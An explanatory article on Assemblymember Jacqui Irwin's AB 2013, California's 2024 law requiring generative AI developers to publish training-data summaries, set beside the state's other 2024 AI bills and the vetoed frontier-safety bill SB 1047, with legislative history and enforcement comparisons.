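# Jacqui Irwin's AB 2013 and California's 2024 AI Bills

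## Jacqui Irwin and the AI bills of 2024

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2013* (2024), known as AB 2013, requires developers who offer generative AI to Californians to publish a description of its training data, the material the AI learned from. Generative AI produces text, images, video or audio resembling that material. Jacqui Irwin, a Democratic member of the state Assembly from Thousand Oaks, wrote the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, approved it on September 28, 2024, and developers had until January 1, 2026, to publish their descriptions.

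Newsom signed most of the AI bills he had to decide on that month, but on September 29 he vetoed the most prominent, Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047) by Senator Scott Wiener. It would have required developers of frontier models, the most capable and costly AI models of their time, to take precautions against catastrophic harm. Much of the technology industry opposed both Wiener's bill and Irwin's, but Newsom signed Irwin's.

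### How a California bill becomes law

"AB" and "SB" stand for Assembly Bill and Senate Bill, depending on the chamber where the bill begins. The legislator who introduces a bill is its author. A policy committee in the author's chamber hears the bill first, with a staff analysis that usually lists supporters and opponents. According to the California Energy Commission's *Overview of Legislative Process*, a bill that spends public money must also pass a fiscal committee, called Appropriations. The whole chamber then votes, and most bills need votes from 41 of the 80 Assembly members or 21 of the 40 senators. The other chamber repeats the process. If it amends the bill, the first chamber must accept the changes in a concurrence vote. The governor can then sign the bill, let it become law without a signature, or veto it, normally within 12 days. The California State Capitol Museum's *Life Cycle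 of a Bill* adds that the Legislature has 60 days to override a veto, which requires a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

### Irwin before AB 2013

Irwin is an engineer by training. KQED's *The Legislature's Top Expert on Tech is Taking on the Industry*, a profile by the news organization CalMatters, reports that she troubleshot launches of the Navy's Trident II missile as a young engineer at Johns Hopkins University's applied physics laboratory. She also worked for Teledyne Technologies, an aerospace and technology conglomerate in Thousand Oaks. She joined the Assembly in 2014, and when she introduced AB 2013 she co-chaired the Legislature's technology and innovation caucus and a national task force of state legislators on AI, cybersecurity and privacy.

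Her early technology laws were mostly about security. Techwire's *TechNet Honoring 2017 Legislators of the Year* mentions a 2015 bill that required at least 35 security assessments of state agencies a year, and a 2016 law that made the state finish a plan for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. AB 1906, signed in 2018, requires makers of internet-connected devices to build in reasonable security features, according to the Office of Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin's *Assemblymember Irwin Bill to prevent hacking of IoT devices signed into law* (2018).

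TechNet, a lobbying group for technology companies, made Irwin a legislator of the year in 2017 (its own announcement dates the honor to 2016), and CompTIA (2018), another trade association, named her its California Tech Champion. Technology companies have given her campaigns at least $288,000. Yet CalMatters, using its Digital Democracy database, found that her votes since 2015 had matched TechNet's positions only 28% of the time. This is evidence against the idea that she votes as the industry wishes, but the measure is crude. It weights minor and major bills equally, and the profile gives no comparable figure for other Democrats. If TechNet often opposed bills that the Democratic majority passed, any loyal Democrat would score low.

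Her critics were thinking mainly of AB 873, a 2019 bill that would have narrowed the definition of personal information in the California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018. The act lets residents find out what personal information a business holds on them, have it deleted and stop its sale, and each of those rights depends on that definition. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 873 (Irwin)* (2019) explained that the bill would exclude information merely "capable of being associated with" a person, and information that pointed only to a household. The bill's sponsor, which in Sacramento means the outside group behind a proposal, was a business coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce.

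Irwin argued that nearly all data is *capable* of being tied to somebody. A store that kept the internet addresses of anonymous visitors, or footage from its security cameras, might have to search all of it to answer one customer's request. To prepare for such requests, it might combine data it would otherwise have kept separate, which is worse for privacy. She also worried that an abusive spouse might use the word "household" to get at a partner's records. Committee staff thought the bill would erode the act and suggested a milder change, replacing "capable" with "reasonably capable".

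The Assembly passed AB 873 by 73 votes to none in May 2019, and *Where Are We Now?*, a tracker by the law firm Akin Gump, shows that the text already contained the milder wording. The bill met more resistance in the Senate Judiciary Committee. Courthouse News' *Efforts to Gut Consumer Privacy Act Largely Fail* describes a hearing that ran almost to midnight, at which Irwin turned down amendments from the chair, Hannah-Beth Jackson. Irwin said that small businesses needed a law they could follow, and that a botched one would invite Congress to override it. She could point out that Californians for Consumer Privacy, whose founder had forced the act's passage with a ballot measure, was neutral on her version. Jackson called the bill dangerous. It failed on a 3–3 vote, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that had opposed it, thanked the committee.

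Irwin's husband, Jon Irwin, was then chief operating officer of Ring, the Amazon-owned maker of video doorbells, and the privacy act applied to Ring. After Politico reported this, Fight for the Future's *California Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin Sides with Amazon over Californians* (2019) called on her to withdraw from the privacy negotiations. Irwin denied any conflict. The Week's *California lawmaker pushing to narrow landmark digital privacy law is married to Ring surveillance doorbell executive* quotes her as saying that her work "is independent of any job or role my husband may have". She also told Politico that it was offensive, given her own professional background, to assume she was working for her husband's employer.

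The unanimous Assembly vote makes it hard to read AB 873 as a favor to one company, but it does not fully answer the campaigners' complaint that Irwin should not have been the one negotiating. The argument over wording also bears on AB 2013, which requires developers to state whether their datasets contain personal information and uses the privacy act's definition of that term. The definition now covers information "reasonably capable of being associated with" a consumer or household.

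Jon Irwin has since left Amazon. The couple sold between $300,000 and $3 million of Amazon stock in 2023, and Jacqui Irwin reported acquiring at least $60,000 in cryptocurrency, AI and semiconductor investments that year. More recent filings with the Clerk of the House list joint holdings in a technology fund, worth $100,001 to $250,000, and a smaller stake in a semiconductor fund. She told CalMatters that investments do not influence her decisions. There is no sign that they do in AB 2013, at least, which places a burden on AI companies over their objections.

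Irwin won the 26th Congressional District in November 2026 and will leave the state legislature for Congress in January 2027, as Orozco reported in *Salud Carbajal wins reelection in 24th Congressional District* (2026). The seat was open because Representative Julia Brownley was retiring, and Cook Political Report's *California CA-26 House 2026* had rated it solidly Democratic.

### Her case for AB 2013

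This time Irwin sponsored the bill herself, without a trade group behind it, and TechNet and the Chamber of Commerce opposed it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2013 (Irwin)* (2024), the analysis for the bill's first hearing, gives her reasons. She wrote that companies were adopting AI much faster than consumers were coming to trust it, and that people had fair questions about how these products were made and whether they were better than what they replaced. She argued that trust had to start with the choice of training data, and that someone who knew what went into a product could decide whether to rely on it, compare it with a competitor's, or compensate for its weaknesses.

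Irwin got the idea for AB 2013 at a meeting of the National Conference of State Legislatures, where a doctors' group was discussing the use of AI in dispensing medication. Companies did not have to disclose what they had trained such systems on, so outsiders could not tell whether the systems were biased. Irwin compared this to a drug trial whose only subjects were white suburban men. Other patients might react differently, and a doctor who did not know who had been in the trial would have no reason to suspect it. She told CalMatters that anyone who relies on an AI medical device ought to know which group of people its training data came from.

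The final law mostly doesn't cover devices that work out a dose from a patient's records. Through the spring and early summer, AB 2013 covered AI of every kind, but the version Newsom signed covers only generative AI. Committee staff had explained in April that predictive AI learns from a small, specific dataset to make recommendations, as when Netflix suggests a show, while generative AI learns from enormous collections of text or images to make more of them, as ChatGPT does. A dosing device is normally the predictive kind, so AB 2013 doesn't require its maker to disclose anything to the public unless the product includes a generative model.

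Some developers of generative systems did keep their training data secret, however. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2013 (Irwin)* (2024) notes that OpenAI declined in 2023 to describe how it built the dataset for GPT-4, citing competition and safety. The Assembly committee's staff brought up LAION-5B, a dataset of images scraped from the web that many developers had used. Because it was public, researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory were able to search it, and they found 3,226 entries that they suspected were child sexual abuse material. AB 2013 would not open a private dataset to that kind of search, since it requires only a "high-level summary", a general description of the datasets and their sources.

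Hayley Tsukayama of the EFF, which had fought Irwin in 2019, now backed the idea and compared the disclosure to a list of ingredients. Reading the list, she said, is sometimes much easier than tasting the finished dish and guessing. A co-founder of the Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for disclosure by AI companies, made a similar comparison in his Senate testimony. The group's *California's Training Data Transparency Act moves to Senate floor* quotes him as saying that "we know more about what's in this pack of gum" than about AI models.

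The comparison with food labels works well for bias and copyright, where people mostly want to know what went into the model. It works less well for Irwin's hope that consumers would compare products. Food labels allow comparison because every manufacturer fills in the same boxes and shoppers understand entries such as sugar. Oakland Privacy, a local advocacy group that supported AB 2013, warned at the first hearing that without some rules about format, companies might post documents "virtually useless to anyone but a highly trained engineer". Summaries written for the general public, however, could leave out what an engineer would need.

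### The package

How many AI bills did Newsom sign? His office put the number at 17 in a release of September 29, the Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI, protect Californians* (2024). The list further down the same release has 18 bills on it. The lower number spread anyway, and the law firm client note Perkins Coie's *AB 2013* (2024) repeats it. A firm that tracks state legislation also arrived at 18, in MultiState's *California's Newsom Signs 18 AI Bills But Vetoes SB 1047*, but its 18 are not quite the governor's. Once a couple of mistyped bill numbers are put right, MultiState has AB 2905, on automated phone calls, where the governor's office has AB 1008, on personal information stored in AI systems. Together the two lists make 19 laws:

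| Subject | Laws |
|---|---|
| Disclosure by AI developers | AB 2013 (training data); SB 942 (provenance disclosure: a visible label or hidden mark showing that AI made or altered something) |
| Election deepfakes | AB 2355 (labels on political advertisements); AB 2655 (duties of large online platforms); AB 2839 (limits on deceptive election material) |
| Sexual deepfakes and images of child abuse | AB 1831 and SB 1381 (child abuse images made with AI); SB 926 (a crime of distributing fakes of real people); SB 981 (reporting and removal on social media) |
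| Performers' likenesses | AB 1836 (digital replicas of the dead); AB 2602 (contracts for replicas of the living) |
| Health care | AB 3030 (notice to patients that AI wrote a message); SB 1120 (insurers' use of AI in coverage decisions) |
| Schools | AB 2876 (AI literacy in the curriculum); SB 1288 (a working group on AI in education) |
| State government and general law | AB 2885 (one definition of AI); AB 1008 (personal information held in AI systems); SB 896 (risks to infrastructure, and the state's own use of AI) |
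| Automated phone calls | AB 2905 (notice that a voice is artificial) |

Seven of the 19 bills, more than on any other subject, deal with deepfakes (realistic fabricated images, video or audio of real people). Within days of the release, a federal judge blocked most of one of them, AB 2839, with a preliminary injunction, which stops enforcement while a lawsuit goes on.

Frontier safety has no row in the table because SB 1047 was the one major bill on it. MultiState's analysts thought the dividing line was that the bills Newsom signed dealt with the use of AI and the conduct of people using it, while SB 1047 targeted the models themselves. AB 2013 fits that account badly because, as the analysts themselves said, it applies to developers. SB 942 also applies to developers.

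The signed laws came from a larger group of bills. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *2023-24 Legislative Bill Summary* counts 22 AI bills and one resolution that came to that committee in 2024. Its chapter on AI describes 32 bills from the two-year session, though it leaves out a few on the governor's list, such as AB 2655 and AB 2839. Fifteen of the 32 became law, including one in 2023 and one whose author had first replaced its AI provisions with something else. Newsom vetoed three: SB 1047; SB 892, on how state agencies buy automated decision systems; and SB 1220, a bill against replacing call-center workers with AI in public benefits programs.

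The other 14 bills never reached him. They included AB 2930, a broad measure on automated decisions that affect people's lives, and AB 3211, which would have extended provenance rules to cameras and large platforms. AB 3204, which was closely related to AB 2013, would have set up a public register of organizations that train AI on personal data. It failed in the Assembly Appropriations Committee, and half of the 14 bills failed in either that committee or its Senate counterpart. Both policy committees' analyses mark AB 2013 as nonfiscal, and nonfiscal bills generally don't need a hearing in Appropriations.

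## What the four kinds of bill required

AB 2013 applies to a company when it releases a generative AI system, and SB 942 applies when more than a million people a month use the company's system. SB 1047 would have applied before a company began training its model. The three election bills apply mostly to political campaigns, to people who spread fabricated material about an election, and to the platforms that host it.

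The table compares the bills as the Legislature passed them in 2024, without later amendments. The Unfair Competition Law, listed in the first row, is a general California statute that lets the Attorney General and others sue over unlawful business practices.

| Bill | Who it covers | What triggers the duty | Main duty | Who enforces it | Cost of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB 2013 | Developers of generative AI, of any size | Offering a new or substantially modified system to Californians | Publish a summary of the training data | Nobody named; probably the Attorney General, under the Unfair Competition Law | None stated; up to $2,500 per violation under the Unfair Competition Law |
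| SB 942 | Makers of generative AI with over 1,000,000 monthly users | Public access in California | Free detection tool; hidden mark; optional visible mark | Attorney General, city attorneys, county counsel | $5,000 per violation; each day is a separate violation |
| AB 2655 | Platforms with at least 1,000,000 California users | A report of deceptive election content | Remove or label it within 72 hours | Candidates, officials, public prosecutors | Court order only |
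| AB 2839 | Anyone | Distributing deceptive election content near an election | Don't knowingly distribute it with malice; label satire | Recipients, candidates, committees, elections officials | Court order, damages, legal fees |
| AB 2355 | Political committees | An advertisement made or substantially altered with AI | Label it | Fair Political Practices Commission | Court order; up to $5,000 per violation |
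| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million of computing | Starting to train the model | Safety protocol, shutdown ability, audits, incident reports | Attorney General | Up to 10% of training compute cost for a first harmful violation, then 30%; damages |

### AB 2013: describing the data

AB 2013 defines a developer as anyone, including a state or local agency, who "designs, codes, produces, or substantially modifies" an AI system for public use. The law sets no minimum size for developers, so a student who puts a free image generator online has the same duty as Google to describe the training data.

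AB 2013 doesn't count a developer's affiliates or a hospital's medical staff as members of the public. A company that builds a generative AI tool only for a hospital's doctors therefore seems to have no duty to tell them what data the tool was trained on. The hospital exclusion is odd, given that Irwin got her idea for the bill from a doctors' discussion of AI.

Everyone else must post a high-level summary on their website that covers at least 12 topics:

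- Origin and rights: the sources or owners of the datasets; whether the developer bought or licensed them; and whether they include material under copyright, trademark or patent, or are entirely in the public domain.
- Contents: the number of data points, for which a general range will do, and their types.
- People: whether the datasets include personal information, or aggregate information about groups of consumers.
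- Use: how the datasets serve the system's purpose; whether the developer cleaned or changed them, and why; and whether it used synthetic data, which is artificial data made to resemble real data.
- Dates: when the developer collected the data, and when it first used them.

Six of the 12 topics begin with "whether", and a developer can answer most of those with one word. Nearly any company that trained on text from the open web can truthfully say that its data includes copyrighted work. That doesn't help a novelist find out whether her book was included. The topic of sources and owners could reveal much more, but a developer could describe its sources either as "the public internet" or with a list of ten thousand websites. *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) notes that the statute leaves the level of detail open and that the Attorney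 General had issued no guidance on it.

The same vagueness matters for trade secrets, because AB 2013 has no clause that lets a developer withhold them. Developers may not need one if a general description is enough, but if a court required a detailed inventory, they would have no exception to rely on.

The law covers systems released on or after January 1, 2022, so by the deadline four years later a developer could have to describe data it had gathered before anyone proposed the bill. Goodwin (2025), a law firm's compliance guide, warns that developers who scraped data from many places may not know where some of it came from or who holds the rights.

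After the deadline, a developer must post the documentation before each release of a new system or a "substantial modification", meaning an update that materially changes how a system works or how well it performs. This includes changes made through fine-tuning, which is further training on additional data. Goodwin points out that this could extend the law beyond the famous AI companies to the many businesses that build products on other companies' models.

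The law is less clear about what those businesses have to describe. Its main clause covers data "used by the developer" to train the system, which for a business that only fine-tunes would be the data it added. But the summary must cover the datasets used in the system's "development", which a court could read to include everything the original model was trained on. The narrower reading makes more sense, because the broader one would require small companies to disclose data that probably only their suppliers have seen.

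AB 2013 exempts systems whose sole purpose is to help ensure security and integrity, systems whose sole purpose is to operate aircraft in the national airspace, and systems developed for national security, military or defense purposes and available only to a federal entity. A company that sells one version of a chatbot to the Pentagon and another to the public must still describe the training data for the public version.

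### Who could enforce AB 2013

AB 2013 sets no penalty and assigns no one to enforce it. Sokhansanj expects enforcement to go through the Unfair Competition Law, probably at the Attorney General's discretion. That law prohibits any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice, so a company that violates another statute can be sued under it. The California Attorney General lists the remedies as an injunction and a civil penalty of up to $2,500 per violation. *Civil Penalty for Violation of Chapter*, the section that sets the penalty, also lets district attorneys and the lawyers for some large cities and counties sue for it.

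Frankfurt Kurnit, another law firm, reads the legislative analysis of AB 2013 as allowing private suits too. These would be harder to win, because California's unfair competition statute requires a private plaintiff to have "lost money or property as a result of" the unfair practice. According to the Attorney General's table of *Elder Abuse Laws*, which covers the same statute, private plaintiffs can get their money back or an injunction, but not damages or civil penalties.

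An illustrator may suspect that a company trained its model on her drawings, but she would have lost any income the training took from her even if the company had posted a perfect summary of its data. A customer who would not have paid for a product if the company had described its data has a better argument that the missing summary caused a loss, though the refund might be small.

### SB 942: marking what AI makes

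SB 942, by Senator Josh Becker, concerns the output of AI systems. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 942* (2024) defines a covered provider as a person or company that produces a generative AI system with more than 1,000,000 monthly visitors or users. The system must be publicly accessible in California, but the users need not be Californians. As TechInformed explains, a system that generates text can meet this definition, but the duties apply only to images, video and audio, so a chatbot that produces only text has nothing to mark.

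A provider must offer a free tool for checking whether its system made or altered a piece of content. The user uploads a file or pastes a link, and the tool shows any information it finds about the content's origin, except personal information. Each tool only has to detect content from its own provider's system, so a journalist with a suspicious photograph might have to try several. Providers must also let other software use their tools, so somebody could build a single website that uses them all.

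Providers must also offer a visible mark, which users can decline, but the hidden mark is compulsory. As far as is feasible and reasonable, the hidden mark must carry the provider's name, the system's name and version, the date and time, and a unique identifier. Both marks must be very hard to remove, as far as the technology allows. A person making a fake to deceive people will decline the visible mark, so in the cases that matter most the law depends on someone checking for the hidden one.

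SB 942 requires providers that license their systems to make licensees agree by contract to preserve the hidden mark. If a provider knows that a licensee has disabled the mark, it must revoke the license within 96 hours. The bill exempts services that offer only films, television, video games and similar material that users did not create.

The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day of noncompliance is a separate violation. The Attorney General, a city attorney or a county counsel can sue, and a provider that loses also pays their legal costs. The 2024 text set a start date of January 1, 2026, which lawmakers later postponed.

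### The election bills

Newsom signed all three election bills on September 17, 2024. California already had a 2019 law against manipulated recordings of candidates in the 60 days before an election, according to Skadden's *California Enacts New Laws to Combat AI-Generated Deceptive Election Content* (2024). The new bills lengthened that period and covered more people.

Suppose a fake video of a candidate accepting a bribe appears a month before election day. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2655* (2024) requires a platform that had at least 1,000,000 California users in the past year to give residents a way to report such a video and to reply within 36 hours. If the video meets the law's definition of deceptive content, and the platform knows this or recklessly ignores it, the platform must remove the video within 72 hours of the report. It must also find and remove copies.

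The duty to remove material runs from 120 days before an election to election day, or to 60 days after it for material about elections officials. Some other deceptive content needs only a label, starting six months before the election. Satire and parody are exempt. Candidates, officials and public prosecutors can ask a court to order compliance, but they need "clear and convincing evidence". Common Cause, a government-reform group, stresses that the bill carries no criminal or civil liability, so a platform that loses in court must remove the material but pays no penalty for having left it up.

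The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2839* (2024) would apply to the person who spread the video. It prohibits anyone from knowingly distributing such material with malice, which it defines as knowing that the material is false or recklessly disregarding the truth. The ban protects candidates, elections officials, elected officials and voting equipment. Anyone who sees or hears the material can sue for an injunction, and in many cases for damages.

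Satire is exempt from AB 2839 only if it carries a label, and the lettering must be at least as large as the biggest text in the image. In a video, the label must stay on screen throughout. The label could therefore cover much of a comedian's joke. Lawmakers amended this part of the Elections Code in September 2026 (LegiScan, *CA AB502*, 2026).

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2355* (2024) is milder. It requires political committees, including candidates' own campaign organizations, to label an advertisement if they use AI to make a realistic image, recording or video for it, or to alter one so much that viewers would understand it quite differently. The label must read "Ad generated or substantially altered using artificial intelligence." Cropping a picture or adjusting its color doesn't require a label.

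The Office of the Governor of California (2024) announced that the Fair Political Practices Commission, the state's campaign-finance regulator, would enforce the rule. The commission can seek an injunction or a penalty of up to $5,000 per violation. Of the three election bills, only AB 2355 is purely a transparency rule. It would let a committee run the bribery video with a label, although AB 2839 could still make the committee liable for the deception.

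### SB 1047: preventing catastrophe

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defined a "covered model" as one that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, where that computing cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. Fine-tuning a covered model could create another one, but only if it took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the computing thresholds. The bill fixed the dollar amounts, apart from adjustments for inflation, so no regulator could have extended it to cheaper models, even if those models were dangerous.

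Developers of covered models had to take reasonable care against "critical harm". This included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also included mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage, from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or from a model acting with little human oversight in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Other harms of similar severity counted too, but harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not.

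Before training began, the developer had to secure the model against theft and misuse, build the ability to shut it down completely, and write a safety and security protocol that set out a testing procedure and the conditions for a shutdown. A full shutdown meant stopping the training and every copy the developer controlled, but not copies that other people had downloaded and were running themselves.

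Before releasing the model, the developer had to test whether it could cause critical harm and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. The bill prohibited release if an unreasonable risk remained. An outside auditor had to check compliance every year from 2026. Companies renting out enough computing power to train a covered model had to find out who their customers were and whether those customers planned to train one.

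Many of the requirements concerned disclosure. The developer had to publish its protocol and each audit report, and could redact only what was necessary to protect public safety, trade secrets or legally confidential information. The Attorney General could demand the unredacted versions. A senior executive had to sign a statement of compliance each year, and the developer had 72 hours to report a safety incident, such as the theft of a model.

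The bill also protected employees who took concerns to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner. If they had reasonable cause to believe that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, the protection applied even when their employer had broken no law and the model was too small for the bill to cover.

SB 1047 therefore required more disclosure than AB 2013, though about safety practices instead of data. The larger difference is that SB 1047 also regulated the practices themselves, so a developer with a terrible safety record would have violated it even if the developer had described that record accurately. A developer can comply with AB 2013 by accurately describing its data, even if the data is terrible.

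Only the Attorney General could seek the bill's main penalty, and only for a violation that caused death, injury, theft or damage to property, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety. The harm did not have to be a critical harm. The maximum penalty for a first violation was 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, rising to 30% for later violations. The Attorney General could also ask for damages, punitive damages and an injunction.

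To hold a developer liable under the bill, the Attorney General would have had to show a violation, even after a disaster. To decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would have considered the quality of its protocol, how faithfully the developer had followed it, and how the protocol compared with those of similar developers. If a developer failed to publish an audit report and no one was harmed, it would have faced a court order but not the percentage penalty.

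### Two companies compared

In this hypothetical example, Newsom has signed SB 1047 and all the laws are in force. A start-up with 50,000 monthly users spends a few thousand dollars fine-tuning someone else's image model. A laboratory with 5 million monthly users has trained its own image model, using more than 10²⁶ operations and $150 million of computing.

AB 2013 binds both companies. The start-up's fine-tuning counts as a substantial modification if it materially changes what the model can do, and the start-up probably wouldn't pay for fine-tuning that didn't. Both face the same maximum penalty of $2,500 per violation, though any fine would matter more to the start-up. AB 2013 doesn't define what counts as one violation, so if either company left its documentation off its website for 30 days, a court might count one violation (up to $2,500) or one for each day (up to $75,000).

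SB 942 covers the laboratory but not the start-up, which has only a twentieth of the users needed to be covered. But if the start-up licensed its model from a covered provider and disabled the hidden mark, it could lose the license, and a court could order it to stop using the model. A 30-day breach would cost the laboratory $5,000 a day, or $150,000 in total, plus the other side's legal fees.

SB 1047 would have applied only to the laboratory. For a first violation that harmed somebody, the maximum penalty would have been 10% of $150 million, or $15 million, which is 100 times the cost of the SB 942 breach. For a second such violation, it would have been $45 million. Damages would have been added to the penalty, and after a catastrophe they could have been far larger.

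The election bills do not apply to either company just because it builds a model. AB 2655 would apply to the laboratory only if it also ran a service with at least a million California users where people post material. AB 2839 would apply to either company if it knowingly distributed deceptive election content with malice. AB 2355 applies only to political committees.

AB 2013 requires a little work from almost everyone who releases generative AI, while SB 1047 would have required much more from the few companies able to spend $100 million training a single model. That difference could explain why Newsom signed AB 2013 and vetoed SB 1047, but so could doubts about the $100 million threshold or pressure from the companies above it. The wording of the bills is equally consistent with all three explanations.

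## Why AB 2013 was signed and SB 1047 vetoed

On August 19, 2024, lawmakers amended both AB 2013 and SB 1047, mostly to address objections from AI companies and other businesses. AB 2013 then passed both chambers with no votes against it. SB 1047 also passed, but with more opposition than in the spring.

### How AB 2013 lost its opponents

When Irwin introduced AB 2013 in January, it covered every kind of AI but required only a short description of each dataset. Drafts in CalMatters' Digital Democracy database show that the bill was expanded before it was narrowed. In April, Irwin added requirements to disclose, among other things, the number of data points, sample values, and whether the data included copyrighted material or personal information.

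The California Chamber of Commerce objected on behalf of a coalition of technology, banking and insurance groups. It argued in a letter that developers distinguish themselves partly by choosing good data, so disclosure could give away trade secrets. The Assembly privacy committee's staff thought this argument had some merit. They wrote that even if no single item on the list was secret, a competitor might combine the items to work out exactly what data a developer had used. They proposed the phrase "high-level summary" to prevent that.

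The Chamber also doubted that the disclosures would help anyone, because a model trained on suitable data can still do a particular job badly. That is true, but people could use the disclosures to rule a product out. A doctor who learned that a system's medical training data came only from adults would have good reason not to use the system for children.

The committee passed the bill 8–1 on April 30, and the Assembly passed it 56–8 on May 20. All eight votes against it came from Republicans.

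By late June the Senate Judiciary Committee listed 11 groups opposed to AB 2013. TechNet and its allies wanted the bill to cover only high-risk systems. They also argued that its definition of AI might cover regression, a statistical method that can be as simple as fitting a line to data. They suggested adding to the definition that AI operates with "varying levels of autonomy", although the bill had contained nearly the same words since May. The committee passed the bill 10–1.

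| Objection | What Irwin changed | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure would reveal trade secrets | A summary instead of a description of each dataset; ranges instead of exact numbers; no sample values | No exemption for trade secrets |
| The bill covered low-risk systems | Generative AI only | The same duty for high-risk and low-risk generative systems |
| The definitions were vague | A new definition of AI, then the limit to generative AI | A list of topics that is still open-ended |
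| Developers might lack records of older systems | Nothing released before 2022; no need to say when a dataset was last used | Some systems older than the law |
| The bill should rule out private lawsuits | Nothing | Silence on who can sue |

Irwin made the most important change on August 19, when she limited the bill to generative AI. The coalition had asked for something slightly different. Software that screens job applicants or sets insurance premiums is usually predictive, so the bill no longer covered much of the AI with the greatest effect on people's lives, though it still covered chatbots, even those with trivial uses. The California Labor Federation had supported AB 2013 because employers were using AI to hire and evaluate workers. The Senate's analysis of August 20 still quoted the federation's letter, in which it praised the bill for covering any system that "makes predictions,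 recommendations, or decisions".

The same analysis lists only three opponents: TechNet, the Chamber of Progress and the Software & Information Industry Association. The list no longer includes the bankers, the land title association or any of the three insurance groups. These groups had the most to gain from the change, since banks and insurers rely heavily on predictive AI. The California Chamber of Commerce is also missing from the list, although the body of the analysis still calls it an opponent, probably because staff reused their text from June. The software association still complained that the bill covered old systems and low-risk ones. The amendments did more to satisfy industries that could now ignore the bill than companies that still had to comply.

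The Senate passed AB 2013 by 38–0 on August 26. Roger Niello, the only senator to vote against it in committee, now voted for it. The Assembly accepted the changes 75–0 the next day.

The staff summary for that last vote said only the original developer of a system would have to disclose anything, even if another company later fine-tuned it. The bill's text doesn't clearly support this, because it counts anyone who "substantially modifies" a system as a developer. If the state sued a start-up that fine-tunes other companies' models, the start-up could cite the summary in its defense.

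### How SB 1047 kept its opponents

SB 1047 went through ten rounds of amendments, against four for AB 2013, according to FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). The earlier drafts in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) were stricter. One had no $100 million threshold and covered any model likely to perform as well as one trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2024, however little computing the developer had used. A new state office, the Frontier Model Division, would have overseen developers, who would have had to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury. The Senate passed a version with the division and the perjury clause 32–1 on May 21.

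In August, Wiener gave up both. Developers would instead send the Attorney General an ordinary statement of compliance. The test for releasing a model also became easier to meet, because the bill now referred to an unreasonable risk that the model "will" cause critical harm, rather than "can". Another change made the bill stricter by moving the first outside audits from 2028 to 2026. A supporter told CalMatters (2024) that losing the division weakened the bill but that he still wanted it to pass.

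Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had asked for several of these changes. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, then wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Elon Musk, who owned the AI company xAI, also supported the bill. OpenAI, Google and Meta remained opposed. OpenAI argued that the federal government should handle risks to national security and that a state law could drive engineers and companies out of California.

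Researchers also disagreed about SB 1047. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for their work on neural networks, supported the bill. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford and Andrew Ng, a founder of Google Brain, opposed it, and Li warned that it would hurt universities and developers who share their models openly. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) opens with a public letter in which current and former employees of frontier AI companies warned of dangers including human extinction. The letter supports Wiener's view of the problem but does not endorse his bill.

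Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the US House, opposed SB 1047, and eight other California Democrats in the House urged Newsom to veto it. One of the eight, Anna Eshoo, had introduced a federal bill on training data disclosure that the state Senate Judiciary Committee's staff cited in their analysis of AB 2013.

The California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2024) for August 28 records that Irwin, despite having her own AI bill, voted against Wiener's SB 1047. It passed 48–16, with seven Democrats, including Irwin, and nine Republicans opposed. (Fortune (2024) gave an early count of 41–9.) On the same day Irwin voted for AB 2655, which requires large platforms to remove election deepfakes, so she was not against all strict rules for technology companies. The journal doesn't give her reasons.

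The Senate accepted the Assembly's amendments to SB 1047 by 30–9 on August 29, though only one senator had voted against a stricter version in May. The bill's 48 votes in the Assembly were six short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto. This probably made little difference to Newsom's decision, because overrides are so rare in California.

### The veto message

In his veto message to the Senate, Newsom (2024) first criticized SB 1047 for selecting models by computing power and cost. He wrote that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous or more so. He was right that size is a rough guide to danger. A model trained on virus genomes could cost far less than $100 million and still help someone design a weapon. But that is a reason to extend the bill's requirements to small models as well, and the veto kept those requirements from applying to models of any size.

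Wiener replied that Newsom's veto message criticized the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. Both criticisms can be fair, since a badly placed threshold could burden harmless models while missing dangerous ones. But Newsom's objection to regulating models by size was probably not decisive, because a year later he signed Wiener's next frontier bill, SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

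Newsom also feared that a law covering only the largest models would give the public a "false sense of security". He offered no evidence that people would react that way, and the same objection could be made to almost any law that deals with part of a problem. AB 2013 seems more open to this criticism than SB 1047. Someone who reads a summary of training data on a company's website may assume that an outsider has checked it. AB 2013 doesn't require such a check, whereas SB 1047 would have required an annual audit.

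He next objected that SB 1047 ignored how people would use a model. It applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, whether or not anyone used it for important decisions or with sensitive data. This objection has some merit. A company that trained a huge model only to sort photographs would have needed a safety protocol and an auditor. But a developer often can't know in advance what a general-purpose model will do, because a model that helps one customer write birthday cards might also help another attack a power grid.

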